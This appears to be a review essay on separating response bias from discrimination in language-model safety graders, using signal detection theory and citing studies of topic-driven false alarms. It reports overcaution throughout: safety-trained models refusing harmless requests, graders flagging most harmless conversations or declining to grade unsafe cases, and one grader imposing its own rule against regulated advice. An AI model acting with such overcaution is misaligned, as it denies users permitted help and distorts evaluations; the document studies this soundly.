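# Separating response bias from discrimination ability in language model judges

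## What does a grader's verdict mix together, and how can the parts be measured?

A language model grader, or judge, is a language model that scores or classifies text, usually text that another language model wrote. A developer gives it the text with an instruction such as "Is this harmful? Answer yes or no" and records the answer. Suppose the text is about nerve agents and the grader answers yes. The grader may have detected something harmful, such as a usable recipe. Or the subject alone may have made a yes more likely, in which case a museum label about the same chemicals could also get a yes. The developer can't tell which from the answer alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separately measures how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart and how readily the observer answers yes. Researchers have begun to apply it to language models.

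Developers use language models as graders because human experts, the gold standard for assessing model outputs, take too much time and money (*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, 2026). Zheng and colleagues studied model graders systematically in 2023 and found that capable models could grade at scale, but with systematic biases. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a grader's instructions typically cover correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction-following. A grader can also look for harm, factual error or good argument. The target property is whatever the grader has to detect. Developers use the verdicts to evaluate models, train them and build datasets (*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, 2026), so a bias in the verdicts can affect all three.

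### Where caution about a subject comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Part of post-training is safety training, in which the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing them. But harmful requests also contain ordinary words and situations, and a model can learn to refuse requests because they contain those.

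Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by removing the harm from the training requests and keeping the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. One small Llama model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and 71% after it, even though the training mix also included harmless requests with helpful answers. When the mix contained only harmful requests, the model refused all of the cleaned-up requests.

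The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned another small Llama model on 256 safety examples and about a thousand ordinary ones. When the safety answers opened with a stock apology and refusal, the model answered only 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of safe questions with dangerous-looking wording, and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the safety answers kept only the explanation of what was wrong with the request, the model answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A single word can also trigger a refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a small Qwen model almost never refused and added an unrelated alarming word at the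 end. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with a neutral word.

These are small models, and some of the safety training was crude. Large commercial models do much better. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, without the additional safeguards used in deployment, refused 90% of malicious coding requests and helped with 98% of legitimate but sensitive ones. All of these figures are about answering requests rather than grading texts, so they give a reason to suspect, but don't show, that graders react to a text's subject.

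### What a single number leaves out

The usual way to test a grader is to run it on texts that people have labelled and report its accuracy or its agreement with the labels. A grader with 75% accuracy gets one text in four wrong, but those errors might all be harmless texts that it flagged or all harmful texts that it let through, and a developer would respond differently to each case. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, criticise research on language model judges for using a single accuracy score that combines a judge's ability to tell sound work from flawed work with the amount of doubt it needs before it rejects. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, finds the same mixture in common scores for how well a model's confidence matches its correctness.

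The flag rate, the share of all texts to which the grader answers yes, is even less informative. A flag rate of 70% could come from an excellent grader reading a collection in which 70% of the texts are harmful, or from a program that flags 70% of texts at random. A higher flag rate for texts about weapons than for texts about gardening does not prove much either, since texts about weapons may well be harmful more often.

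### Four outcomes and a threshold

Separating the two kinds of error requires a test set with some texts known to have the target property and others known to lack it. Each verdict then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the text has the property and whether the verdict is yes or no.

| | Grader answers yes | Grader answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Property present | Hit | Miss |
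| Property absent | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Throughout, "yes" means that the property is present. If a "yes" to the grader's question would mean the property is absent (as in "Is this text safe?"), the analyst has to reverse the answers before filling in the table. Two rates then summarize the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of texts with the property for which the grader answers yes. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of texts without the property for which it answers yes. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F.

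The theory that turns these rates into measures came from radar, where an operator has to decide whether a trace on a screen is an aircraft or noise. Engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1940s and early 1950s. Psychologists then applied it to psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, and David Green and John Swets wrote the classic account in a 1966 book. They objected that older methods could not distinguish a person with keen hearing from one who was quick to report a sound.

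Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the model with a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps, sees a vague outline, and must decide whether someone is there. In the theory, the walker's brain combines all the clues into one number, the evidence, and the walker says yes if that number exceeds a threshold. For a grader, the evidence is an internal quantity that tends to be higher for texts with the property being judged. It varies from text to text because some harmless passages look alarming and some harmful ones look bland. In people, part of the variation is noise in the nervous system. A language model with random sampling switched off normally gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its variation comes mainly from the texts.

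The equal-variance Gaussian model also assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution) among texts with the property and another among texts without it, and that the two curves are equally wide. Errors occur because the curves overlap. The threshold is a vertical line across both. H is the share of the area to the right of the line under the curve for texts with the property, and F is the same share for texts without it. Moving the line to the left raises both H and F, so the grader catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. H can rise while F stays the same only if the curves move farther apart.

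### From two rates to two measures

The analyst sees only H and F, not the curves, and uses the z transform to relate them. The transform takes a proportion and returns the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Thus z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. The transform stretches the ends of the scale. The step from .50 to .55 is 0.13 standard deviations, while the step from .90 to .95 is 0.36, because the curve is thinner near the ends and the threshold has to move further to take in another 5% of the texts.

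Now put the zero of the evidence scale halfway between the averages of the two curves, and use their common standard deviation as the unit. Let d′ (pronounced "d prime") be the distance between the averages. Texts without the property then average −d′/2 and texts with it average +d′/2. Let c be the position of the threshold. The upper average lies d′/2 − c above the threshold and the lower one −d′/2 − c above it, where a minus sign means below. Those two distances are exactly what the z transform recovers from the rates:

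z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the discrimination, and adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the grader cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. A c of 0 means the threshold lies at the midpoint, where misses and false alarms are equally common. c is negative when the threshold is lower, which makes the grader answer yes more readily, and positive when it is higher. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulas and sign conventions for language models.

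Landy works through a case with 60 signal trials and 60 no-signal trials, which produce 47 hits and 21 false alarms. H is .783 and F is .35, so z(H) is 0.784, z(F) is −0.385 and d′ is 1.17. The formula above gives a criterion of −0.20, a slight lean towards yes. Landy gives 0.385 for the same data because he measures the threshold from the mean of the no-signal curve instead of the midpoint between the two curves. Both conventions are common, so readers comparing values of c across papers need to check which one each paper uses.

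d′ can't be computed when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The standard correction adds half a trial to each of the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections before computing the rates. In Landy's example, this lowers d′ only from 1.17 to 1.15, but when a test has no misses, the corrected value depends heavily on the number of texts used.

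*Represented but misread* (2026) offers some support for applying these measures to language models: prompt changes meant to bias the answers mainly shifted c and changed d′ by only 0.14 on average. However, the zero point of c is specific to one test set, because easier or harder texts move the midpoint, and Dong and colleagues warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks for this reason. The value of c also does not show why the threshold sits where it does relative to the evidence. A subject that made every text look more harmful to the grader would lower c, and so would a subject that lowered the threshold.

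### Three graders with the same accuracy

Take three graders and a balanced test, half of whose texts are harmful.

| Grader | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .95 | .45 | 75% | 1.77 | −0.76 |
| B | .75 | .25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |
| C | .55 | .05 | 75% | 1.77 | +0.76 |

For grader A, z(.95) is 1.645 and z(.45) is −0.126. The difference is 1.77, and minus half the sum is −0.76. Grader C has the same difference, but minus half the sum is +0.76. All three graders have the same accuracy. Cohen's kappa, a popular measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0.50 for each of them, and so is H − F. But A and C discriminate better than B, because some of their rates are in the tails of the curves, where a given difference in proportion corresponds to a larger difference in z.

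Grader A needs a higher threshold rather than a more capable model. It flags almost half of the harmless texts, which its developer might mistake for a failure to understand what harm is. If the developer moved A's threshold up to the midpoint and changed nothing else, H would fall to .81, F would fall to .19 and accuracy would rise to 81%. A more capable model with A's threshold, say with a d′ of 2.5 and c still at −0.76, would still flag 31% of harmless texts. The same holds for C, except that its threshold should move down. Grader B's threshold is already at the best place for this test, so B can only improve by discriminating better.

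Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose only one text in ten is harmful and the graders' H and F stay the same. Grader A is now right 59% of the time, B still 75% and C 91%. A and C are equally good at telling the texts apart, so the gap between their accuracies doesn't reflect a difference in ability. A program that answered no to every text would be right 90% of the time.

Is a threshold away from the midpoint a fault, then? Not necessarily. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means a second look at a suitcase and a miss can mean a bomb on a plane. High stakes on misses argue for a low threshold, while the rarity of bombs argues for a high one. In terms of distance from the midpoint, his formula for the best threshold becomes

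best c = (1/d′) × ln[(texts without the property ÷ texts with it) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, A's criterion of −0.76 would be ideal for a developer to whom a miss costs about 3.8 times as much as a false alarm. Plenty of safety teams might accept that price, and might want a lower threshold for nerve agents than for shoplifting. The worry about safety-trained graders is a threshold that moves with the subject when nobody chose to move it and the costs give no reason for it.

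Real models show the same pattern as A and C. Dong and colleagues tested two small open models on When2Call, a benchmark that measures how well a model decides when to call a software tool. "Yes" here means calling the tool. Balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate) was .65 for gemma-2-9b and .64 for Phi-3.5-mini, so the two models separated the cases about equally well. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and its criterion on a sample of 600 examples was +0.78. Phi called the tool on most examples, including many where it should not have. Gemma therefore needs to call the tool more often, and Phi less often.

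Chen and colleagues applied the method to graders directly. They had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements, with "yes" meaning "reject". They varied the account of how each recommendation had supposedly been checked. When the graders did not know which restaurant each review described, adding a detailed account where there had been none lowered pooled accuracy from .80 to .70. Hits stayed at or above .99, while false alarms rose from .39 to .60. The estimated d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66 and c from −0.94 to −1.59. Chen and colleagues conclude that the graders had become more inclined to reject recommendations but no less able to tell good ones from bad. They recommend using a more capable model when discrimination is poor and recalibrating when the criterion is misplaced.

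Their conclusion that discrimination stayed constant is plausible, but the hit rate is so near its ceiling that d′ is weak evidence for it. The graders caught all of the roughly 285 flawed recommendations that came with a detailed account, so the half-trial correction largely determines z(H). With ten times as many trials and still no misses, d′ would have been above 3. The rise in false alarms is well supported. Only harder cases, with some misses among them, could settle whether discrimination stayed constant.

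### The whole range of thresholds

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a grader's hit rate and false alarm rate at every threshold. It plots H against F as the threshold moves from very high, where the grader never answers yes and both rates are 0, to very low, where it always answers yes and both are 1. In the equal-variance model, each value of d′ has its own curve, and c fixes the point on it. Graders A and C lie on the same curve, and grader B lies on a lower one. At B's false alarm rate of .25, the curve through A and C reaches a hit rate of .86, compared with B's .75. A grader that cannot discriminate at all stays on the diagonal, where H equals F. An experimenter can plot several points on a grader's curve from a single run by asking for scores on a scale instead of yes or no.

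The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of .5, and perfect separation gives 1. Under the Gaussian model, graders A and C both have an AUC of .89, and B has .83. Because the AUC covers every threshold, it doesn't show which one a grader uses. On the balanced test, A flags 70% of the texts and C flags 30%, even though their AUCs are the same.

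## What is the evidence that language model graders react to the topic?

Several studies show graders flagging harmless texts because of their wording or setting. Most report only false alarms, though, and without hit rates a reader can't tell whether the graders have a lower threshold for flagging or are worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

### False alarms on harmless comments

Websites use language models to decide whether users' comments are toxic. Earlier research, mostly from 2024, attributed the models' false alarms, in which they judge a non-toxic comment to be toxic, to offensive words. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on comments that human annotators had not labelled as toxic, offensive or hateful. They asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic, and used a smaller model to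 sort the comments by whether they contained slurs, insults or profanity. GPT-4o's false alarm rates were as follows.

| Collection | With offensive terms | Without offensive terms |
|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% of 4,264 | 7.9% of 13,605 |
| SBIC | 36% of 6,462 | 7.2% of 23,457 |
| Civil Comments | 49% of 1,381 | 5.6% of 28,619 |

Offensive words clearly raise the false alarm rate, but comments without them are so much more common that they still produced 42% of the false alarms. The 73% for IsHate is probably too high, because its annotators marked hate speech while GPT-4o judged toxicity. A comment can be rude without being hateful, so some of these "false alarms" may be correct. The Civil Comments annotators marked toxicity, so those figures are more reliable. All eleven models that Wang and colleagues ran on Civil Comments had higher false alarm rates when offensive terms were present,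 though this isn't necessarily bias, since an insult is a reasonable clue to toxicity.

To find out what else causes false alarms, Wang and colleagues took short comments without offensive terms and asked the model that had judged each one to describe an imagined author and situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described a heated argument in an online forum. They then used a text-similarity model to measure whether a topic, such as politics, was closer to the imagined scene than to the original comment. A topic's amplification index is the share of comments for which it was closer to the scene minus the share for which it was further away. They subtracted each topic's index for harmless comments that the model had passed from its index for harmless comments that the model had flagged.

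Debate, conspiracy and politics had clearly positive differences in all three models tested, while the differences for racial topics were mostly near zero. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false alarms than the other two models but showed stronger topic associations than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The direction of causation is hard to tell, because a model that labels a comment hostile will tend to infer a quarrel around it. The quarrel could therefore be a result of the verdict rather than a reason for it.

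Their last experiment changed the topic directly. They put a short opening, such as "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments. The control opening mentioned only "something" and "someone". The table gives the percentage of comments that each model flagged.

| Topic and speaker in the opening | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
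| Something, someone | 0.60 | 0.98 | 5.56 |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6.16 |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60 | 1.36 | 5.74 |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76 | 2.14 | 6.62 |

The comments are the same in every row, so the openings must have caused the differences, but the differences are small. The largest was 1.16 percentage points, or 58 of 5,000 comments, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was given a "Republican" opening. This more than doubled its false alarm rate, but shifted it by only about 0.3 standard deviations on the z scale. For GPT-4 Turbo, the largest difference was 13 comments.

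The topic doesn't explain the whole effect either. The Democrat and Republican openings have the same topic and differ only in the speaker, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 39 more comments with the Republican one. And because Wang and colleagues used no toxic comments, there are no hit rates. A political opening might have made the models flag more toxic comments as well, which would be a shift in c, or it might have left those verdicts unchanged, which would be a loss of d′. The models in the main tests are also old, all from 2024 or earlier, and politics is a milder subject than weapons or drugs.

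### Graders that flag almost everything

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested newer graders on real conversations between people and Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Twenty models sorted 2,123 conversations into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". The human annotator judged 465 of the conversations harmless. The share of these that a grader called harmful ranged from .03 for a small Qwen3 model to .90 for Mistral-medium-3, with GPT-5.4 at .26 and Claude Opus 4.6 at .23.

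Qwen3-30B had a false alarm rate of .69 when it answered directly and .12 when it reasoned first. The drop could mean that reasoning made it better at recognising harm, or only that it became less likely to report it. Ren and colleagues don't give the hit rates, so d′ and c can't be computed for this pair. As a hypothetical example, if the model caught 98% of the harmful conversations without reasoning, d′ would be 1.56 and c would be −1.27. If it still caught 98% with reasoning, d′ would rise to 3.23, about double. If it caught only 65% with reasoning, d′ would stay the same, and reasoning would only have raised the threshold for reporting harm.

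Reasoning may have led the model to make more mistakes on harmful conversations. The drop in its false alarm rate from .69 to .12 removes about 265 false alarms, which by itself should raise accuracy on the whole set by 12 percentage points. But Ren and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from reasoning, and they cite this model as an example. If its accuracy didn't rise, additional mistakes on harmful conversations must have offset the gain. In some of these, the model may have detected harm but chosen the wrong category, since a verdict counts as accurate only if the model picks the right one of nine categories.

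Both d′ and c can be estimated for Mistral-medium-3. It flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations. Every conversation it called harmless was harmless, so it missed none of the 1,658 harmful ones. With the half-trial correction, d′ is 2.17 and c is −2.35. The d′ estimate is uncertain because there were no misses to measure. A true miss rate of 0.2% would also fit the data and would lower d′ to about 1.6, but c would still be below −2. This grader can tell the conversations apart to some extent, but its threshold for flagging is so low that it flags most harmless conversations anyway.

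Ren and colleagues also report that 16 of the 20 graders had a precision below 80% in the "no harm" category. Precision here is the share of "no harm" verdicts that are correct, so it falls when a grader calls harmful conversations harmless. Ren and colleagues take the low precision as a sign of over-flagging, but it is a sign of the opposite error. Many of these graders therefore had plenty of misses as well as false alarms, which looks more like poor discrimination than a low threshold.

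The false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary conversations. Ren and colleagues built the collection by running six models over a much larger set and keeping only conversations that at least four of them called unsafe, so several models had already misjudged the harmless ones. (This should make the six models' false alarm rates average at least .67, but the published average is .45. The prompt asked for a safe/unsafe label and a category separately, so the filtering and the published rates may have counted different answers.) The false alarms are also not broken down by subject. In one suggestive example, a man in a role-play drags the user away screaming, and some graders labelled it physical aggression. But the study shows only how much graders differ from one another, not how much any of them reacts to a topic.

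### Disagreement about advice and agreement about violence

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compare topics in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 questions that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 questions about violence, crime and similar matters. Six graders then answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it was a refusal.

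Their measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha for whether the English answers were safe was .60 on the violent subjects and −.04 on the regulated ones. Raw agreement on the regulated subjects was still 74%, because most graders called nearly everything safe. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, called all of them safe.

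Haiku's verdicts seem to depend on the subject, but in a fairly principled way. It rated 73% of the questions themselves as safe, and its verdicts were more consistent than any other grader's when Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded the answers (alpha = .65). So it seems to apply a rule about which fields a language model should stay out of. That is bias only if the rule is wrong, and the study has no correct labels to check the rule against, so its data can't be used to calculate d′ or c.

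Low agreement isn't evidence of poor discrimination either. Graders A and C from the earlier example discriminate equally well, but their thresholds are so far apart that they must disagree on at least 40% of the texts. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused the questions about violence, which may explain the high agreement on that topic, since a refusal is easy to recognise as safe.

### Refusals, disclaimers and research papers

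Caution can also affect scores for properties other than harm. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) cites work by Pasch, who found that model graders rate refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than human evaluators do. Users tend to dislike flat refusals. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), giving general information without usable details hurt users' impressions less than half as much as refusing directly. Training a model on a grader's preferences could therefore make it refuse more than its users want.

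Signs of caution in a harmful answer can also lead a grader to accept it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu prompt about running a deepfake advertising campaign that used a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model answered with step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics at the end. The grader accepted the answer, and its stated reason was the ethics section. This miss is only one case, but a grader that was simply too ready to label answers "harmful" would not have made it.

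Neither finding separates bias from discrimination. A test that did would need refusals labelled as justified or unjustified, and would check whether the grader's scores distinguish them. Pasch's comparison shows that graders and people differ on average, which could happen even if the graders were excellent at telling justified refusals from unjustified ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) acknowledges that graders may inherit safety biases from their own training, and uses two graders from different model families as a precaution, which helps only if the two families don't share those biases.

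Topic also matters for scores that have little to do with safety. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, rate the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. They used the one-to-four-star scale from Britain's national research assessment, and each score was the average of five runs. The word "viruses" appeared in 4.0% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and in 0.9% of those below it. "Questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% of the higher-scoring articles and 5.3% of the lower-scoring ones. Similar differences appeared within single journals, so differences in journal quality don't fully explain them.

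The articles on viruses may be better, and Thelwall points out that human experts also tend to give lower scores to survey research and to studies with patients. He has no expert scores for these articles, so he can't tell a bias from a real difference in quality. He does show that GPT-OSS-120B gives relatively high scores to virus research and Gemma to machine learning. The two sets of scores can't both be right for the same articles, so at least one model is biased. Safety training probably isn't the cause, because it teaches models to be cautious about viruses, and the virus articles got higher scores. Aversion is only one of many possible sources of a topic effect in a grader's scores.

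### When the grader refuses to grade

In the extreme case, a grader reacts to a topic by declining to give any verdict, which can easily go unnoticed. Menezes and colleagues found that their grader would not score two of the six safety items in a Portuguese test, whatever answer they gave it to grade. The grader's provider returns refusals as normal responses rather than errors, so their software had dropped both items without warning and averaged the other four. They had to correct eight earlier reports.

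In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote safe and unsafe prompts for the same scenarios, in English and ten African languages. For example, in a scenario about fake fundraising for refugees in the Congolese city of Goma, the safe prompt asks how to register a charity there, and the unsafe one asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Graders then had to assess other models' answers to these prompts. The table shows how often no verdict came back, even after up to three retries.

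| Grader | Safe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

Azime and colleagues stopped testing Claude Fable 5 early to save money and chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their grader. The figures include judgments that a provider's filter may have blocked, so they may not reflect only the model's own decisions.

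In English, Claude Fable 5 was 18 times as likely to refuse to give a verdict when the prompt was unsafe as when it was safe. If a refusal counts as "unsafe" and any verdict as "safe", its refusals detect unsafe prompts with a d′ of 2.15 in English and 1.79 in the African languages. The safe and unsafe prompts share a scenario, so the refusals depend on more than the general subject. They carry information about intent, though somewhat less in the African languages. By contrast, the refusals that Menezes and colleagues met carried no information about the answers, because the same two items triggered them every time.

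Dropping the refusals therefore changes the test. For Claude Fable 5 in English, it leaves 97% of the cases with safe prompts but only 37% of those with unsafe prompts, and the unsafe cases that remain may well be milder. Two graders that refuse different cases are also scored on different texts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 graders in *JudgeSense* and recorded refusals separately from answers that their software could not read, since the two indicate different things about a grader.

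The table shows how much the counting can matter for a grader that is given 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts and refuses to grade 50 of them. Of the texts it grades, it labels 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones as harmful. It refuses 40 harmful and 10 harmless texts in the upper half of the table, and 25 of each in the lower half.

| Texts refused | Refusal counted as | H | F | d′ | c |
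|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 harmful, 10 harmless | Present | .88 | .28 | 1.76 | −0.30 |
| | Absent | .48 | .18 | 0.87 | +0.48 |
| | Dropped | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| 25 harmful, 25 harmless | Present | .85 | .40 | 1.29 | −0.39 |
| | Absent | .60 | .15 | 1.29 | +0.39 |
| | Dropped | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 |

The same verdicts can make the grader look biased towards "harmful", biased towards "harmless" or perfectly neutral, depending on how refusals are counted. When the grader refuses more often when harm is present, as in the upper half, counting refusals as "present" slightly raises d′ and counting them as "absent" halves it. When refusals are unrelated to harm, d′ falls either way. Dropping refusals gives the same result in both halves, which hides whether they are related to harm.

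How to count a refusal depends on what the developer's software does with it. If the software blocks the text, the refusal counts as a "harmful" verdict, and if it lets the text through, the refusal counts as "harmless". These counts describe the whole system, not what the grader would have said if it had answered. To describe the grader itself, evaluators need to report its refusal rates for harmful and harmless texts alongside its results on the texts it did judge.

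### The comparison that is missing

To separate a reaction to the topic from detection of harm, an experiment has to vary topic and harm independently. Wang and colleagues varied the topic but used only harmless comments. Azime and colleagues varied the harm within each scenario, but every scenario came from a category of risk, so there are no neutral topics for comparison. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese test of safety graders, has the same gap because its safe and unsafe answers all respond to risky or adversarial questions. A search found no study of safety-trained graders that varies both independently.

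## Which experiment separates aversion to a topic from detection of the property?

If topic and harm are correlated in a test set, a grader that recognises only topics can appear to recognise harm. Aversive topics are those that safety training has taught models to treat with caution. Suppose a grader flags 90% of texts on aversive topics and 10% of texts on neutral topics, whether or not the texts are harmful. The test set has 100 harmful texts, 80 of them on aversive topics, and 100 harmless texts, 20 of them on aversive topics.

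| | Harmful texts | Flagged | Harmless texts | Flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversive topics | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Neutral topics | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| All texts | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 | 1.29 |

Within each topic, the grader flags harmful and harmless texts at the same rate, so it cannot tell them apart. It is also very strongly biased, with c at −1.28 on aversive topics and +1.28 on neutral ones. These biases cancel out over the whole set, where H is .74 and F is .26. That gives a d′ of 1.29 and a c of 0, the same values as an unbiased grader with moderate ability.

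Real test sets can have the same flaw. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks in which a model looks at an image, reads a request and decides whether the situation is safe. In one, the unsafe photographs tended to be larger files. A rule that called a photograph unsafe if its longest side was over 640 pixels got 82.3% of the cases right, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models tested. On a version of the benchmark that balanced image size, the rule did no better than chance. A model has more reason to use topic as a shortcut than image size, because topic is a real clue to harm.

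### Four cells

A crossed design includes texts for every combination of topic and property, ideally in equal numbers. Psychologists have used the same design to test whether people judge an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is. For harm, the four cells could look like this.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Aversive topic | Usable instructions for making a nerve agent | A museum label about nerve agents |
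| Neutral topic | A weaning guide that recommends honey for a three-month-old | A weaning guide that says to wait until the first birthday before giving honey |

(Honey can carry spores that cause botulism in babies.) Each topic now has its own hit rate and false alarm rate, and therefore its own d′ and c.

The test set also needs harmful texts on bland subjects, which are easy to forget. Without them, the hit rate for neutral topics can't be measured, and a grader that relies on alarming subjects looks better than it is. These texts are also hard for classifiers. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that when the correct label was "harmful advice", models mostly either answered "safe", because the advice did not read as harmful on its own, or named the illegal act behind the advice. This happened in models that differed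 a hundredfold in size.

An experimenter can test for aversion to a topic most cleanly with a property that can be varied independently of the topic, such as factual error. Harm is harder to separate from topic because the subject is part of what makes a text dangerous. "The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997" is true but becomes false if the year is changed to 1987, and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" becomes false if the year is changed to 1899. Both errors are ten years, so a grader should not report more errors in sentences about chemical weapons. However, the result may not carry over to judgments of harm.

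### Matched pairs

Harmful and harmless texts can also differ in length, tone, vocabulary and source, and a grader could use any of these to tell them apart. The best protection is to write the texts in pairs that differ only in the property, like the two weaning guides, because a grader can't use anything that both texts share. In two of the benchmarks that Barrios and Barrios audited, the safe and unsafe images in each pair come with the same request, so models given only the request had an AUC of exactly .5. In a third, HoliSafe, the requests differ, and the median model reached .83 without being given any image.

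A nearly perfect score on a broad collection of requests can hide poor discrimination within a topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested five probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. Their AUCs were .996 to .999 on a broad collection of harmful and harmless requests, but .70 to .86 on 70 pairs that each contained a harmful and a harmless request about the same topic. With thresholds chosen on the broad data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. Schwarz tested probes, not graders, and had no neutral topics for comparison.

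Language models wrote Schwarz's candidate pairs, with instructions to change the requested action but keep the topic and form of the request. Schwarz then reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. A request counted as harmful only if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm, so dangerous vocabulary alone was not enough.

Some pairs that look matched don't hold the topic constant. *False Sense of Security* (2025) changed "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". This keeps the sentence form but changes both topic and harm, so a grader that flags only the bomb request could be reacting to either. Such pairs can show whether a detector relies on sentence form. Some detectors did, and in the worst case one classified only 8% of the harmless versions correctly.

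The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) comes closer. Each harmful prompt has a harmless "mirror" that keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but has a legitimate purpose. But each mirror is also written from the viewpoint of a scholar or defender and ends with a statement that the content must not give operational detail. A grader could sort the pairs by that last sentence alone, so using them as a test set would inflate d′.

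Small differences in wording are hard to remove. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) kept a running count of words that appeared in only one member of a pair, and used it to balance later pairs. By the end, "never" still appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than only on the harmless side. "Own" appeared only on the harmless side in 14,815 more pairs than only on the harmful side. A round of editing then roughly halved both imbalances.

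Texts from different collections differ even more. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier used features of a model's activations to identify which dataset a text came from, with 96.6% accuracy. If the harmful texts come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, a grader can score well by telling the collections apart, so both kinds should come from the same source. Before running the grader, an experimenter can also train a classifier on word counts and test it on pairs it has not seen. If it predicts the labels well, the experimenter should read the words it relies on. Some may express the property itself, as "wait" does in the weaning guide, but others will be incidental to how the texts were written.

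All four cells also need the same grader prompt and model version. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording a grader's prompt without changing its meaning moved the share of answers classified as harmful by 10.8 percentage points on average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders. Every change of version made the scores harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If the provider updated the model between the neutral and the aversive texts, the result could look like an effect of topic, so the grader should receive the texts in mixed order.

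### Which harmless texts?

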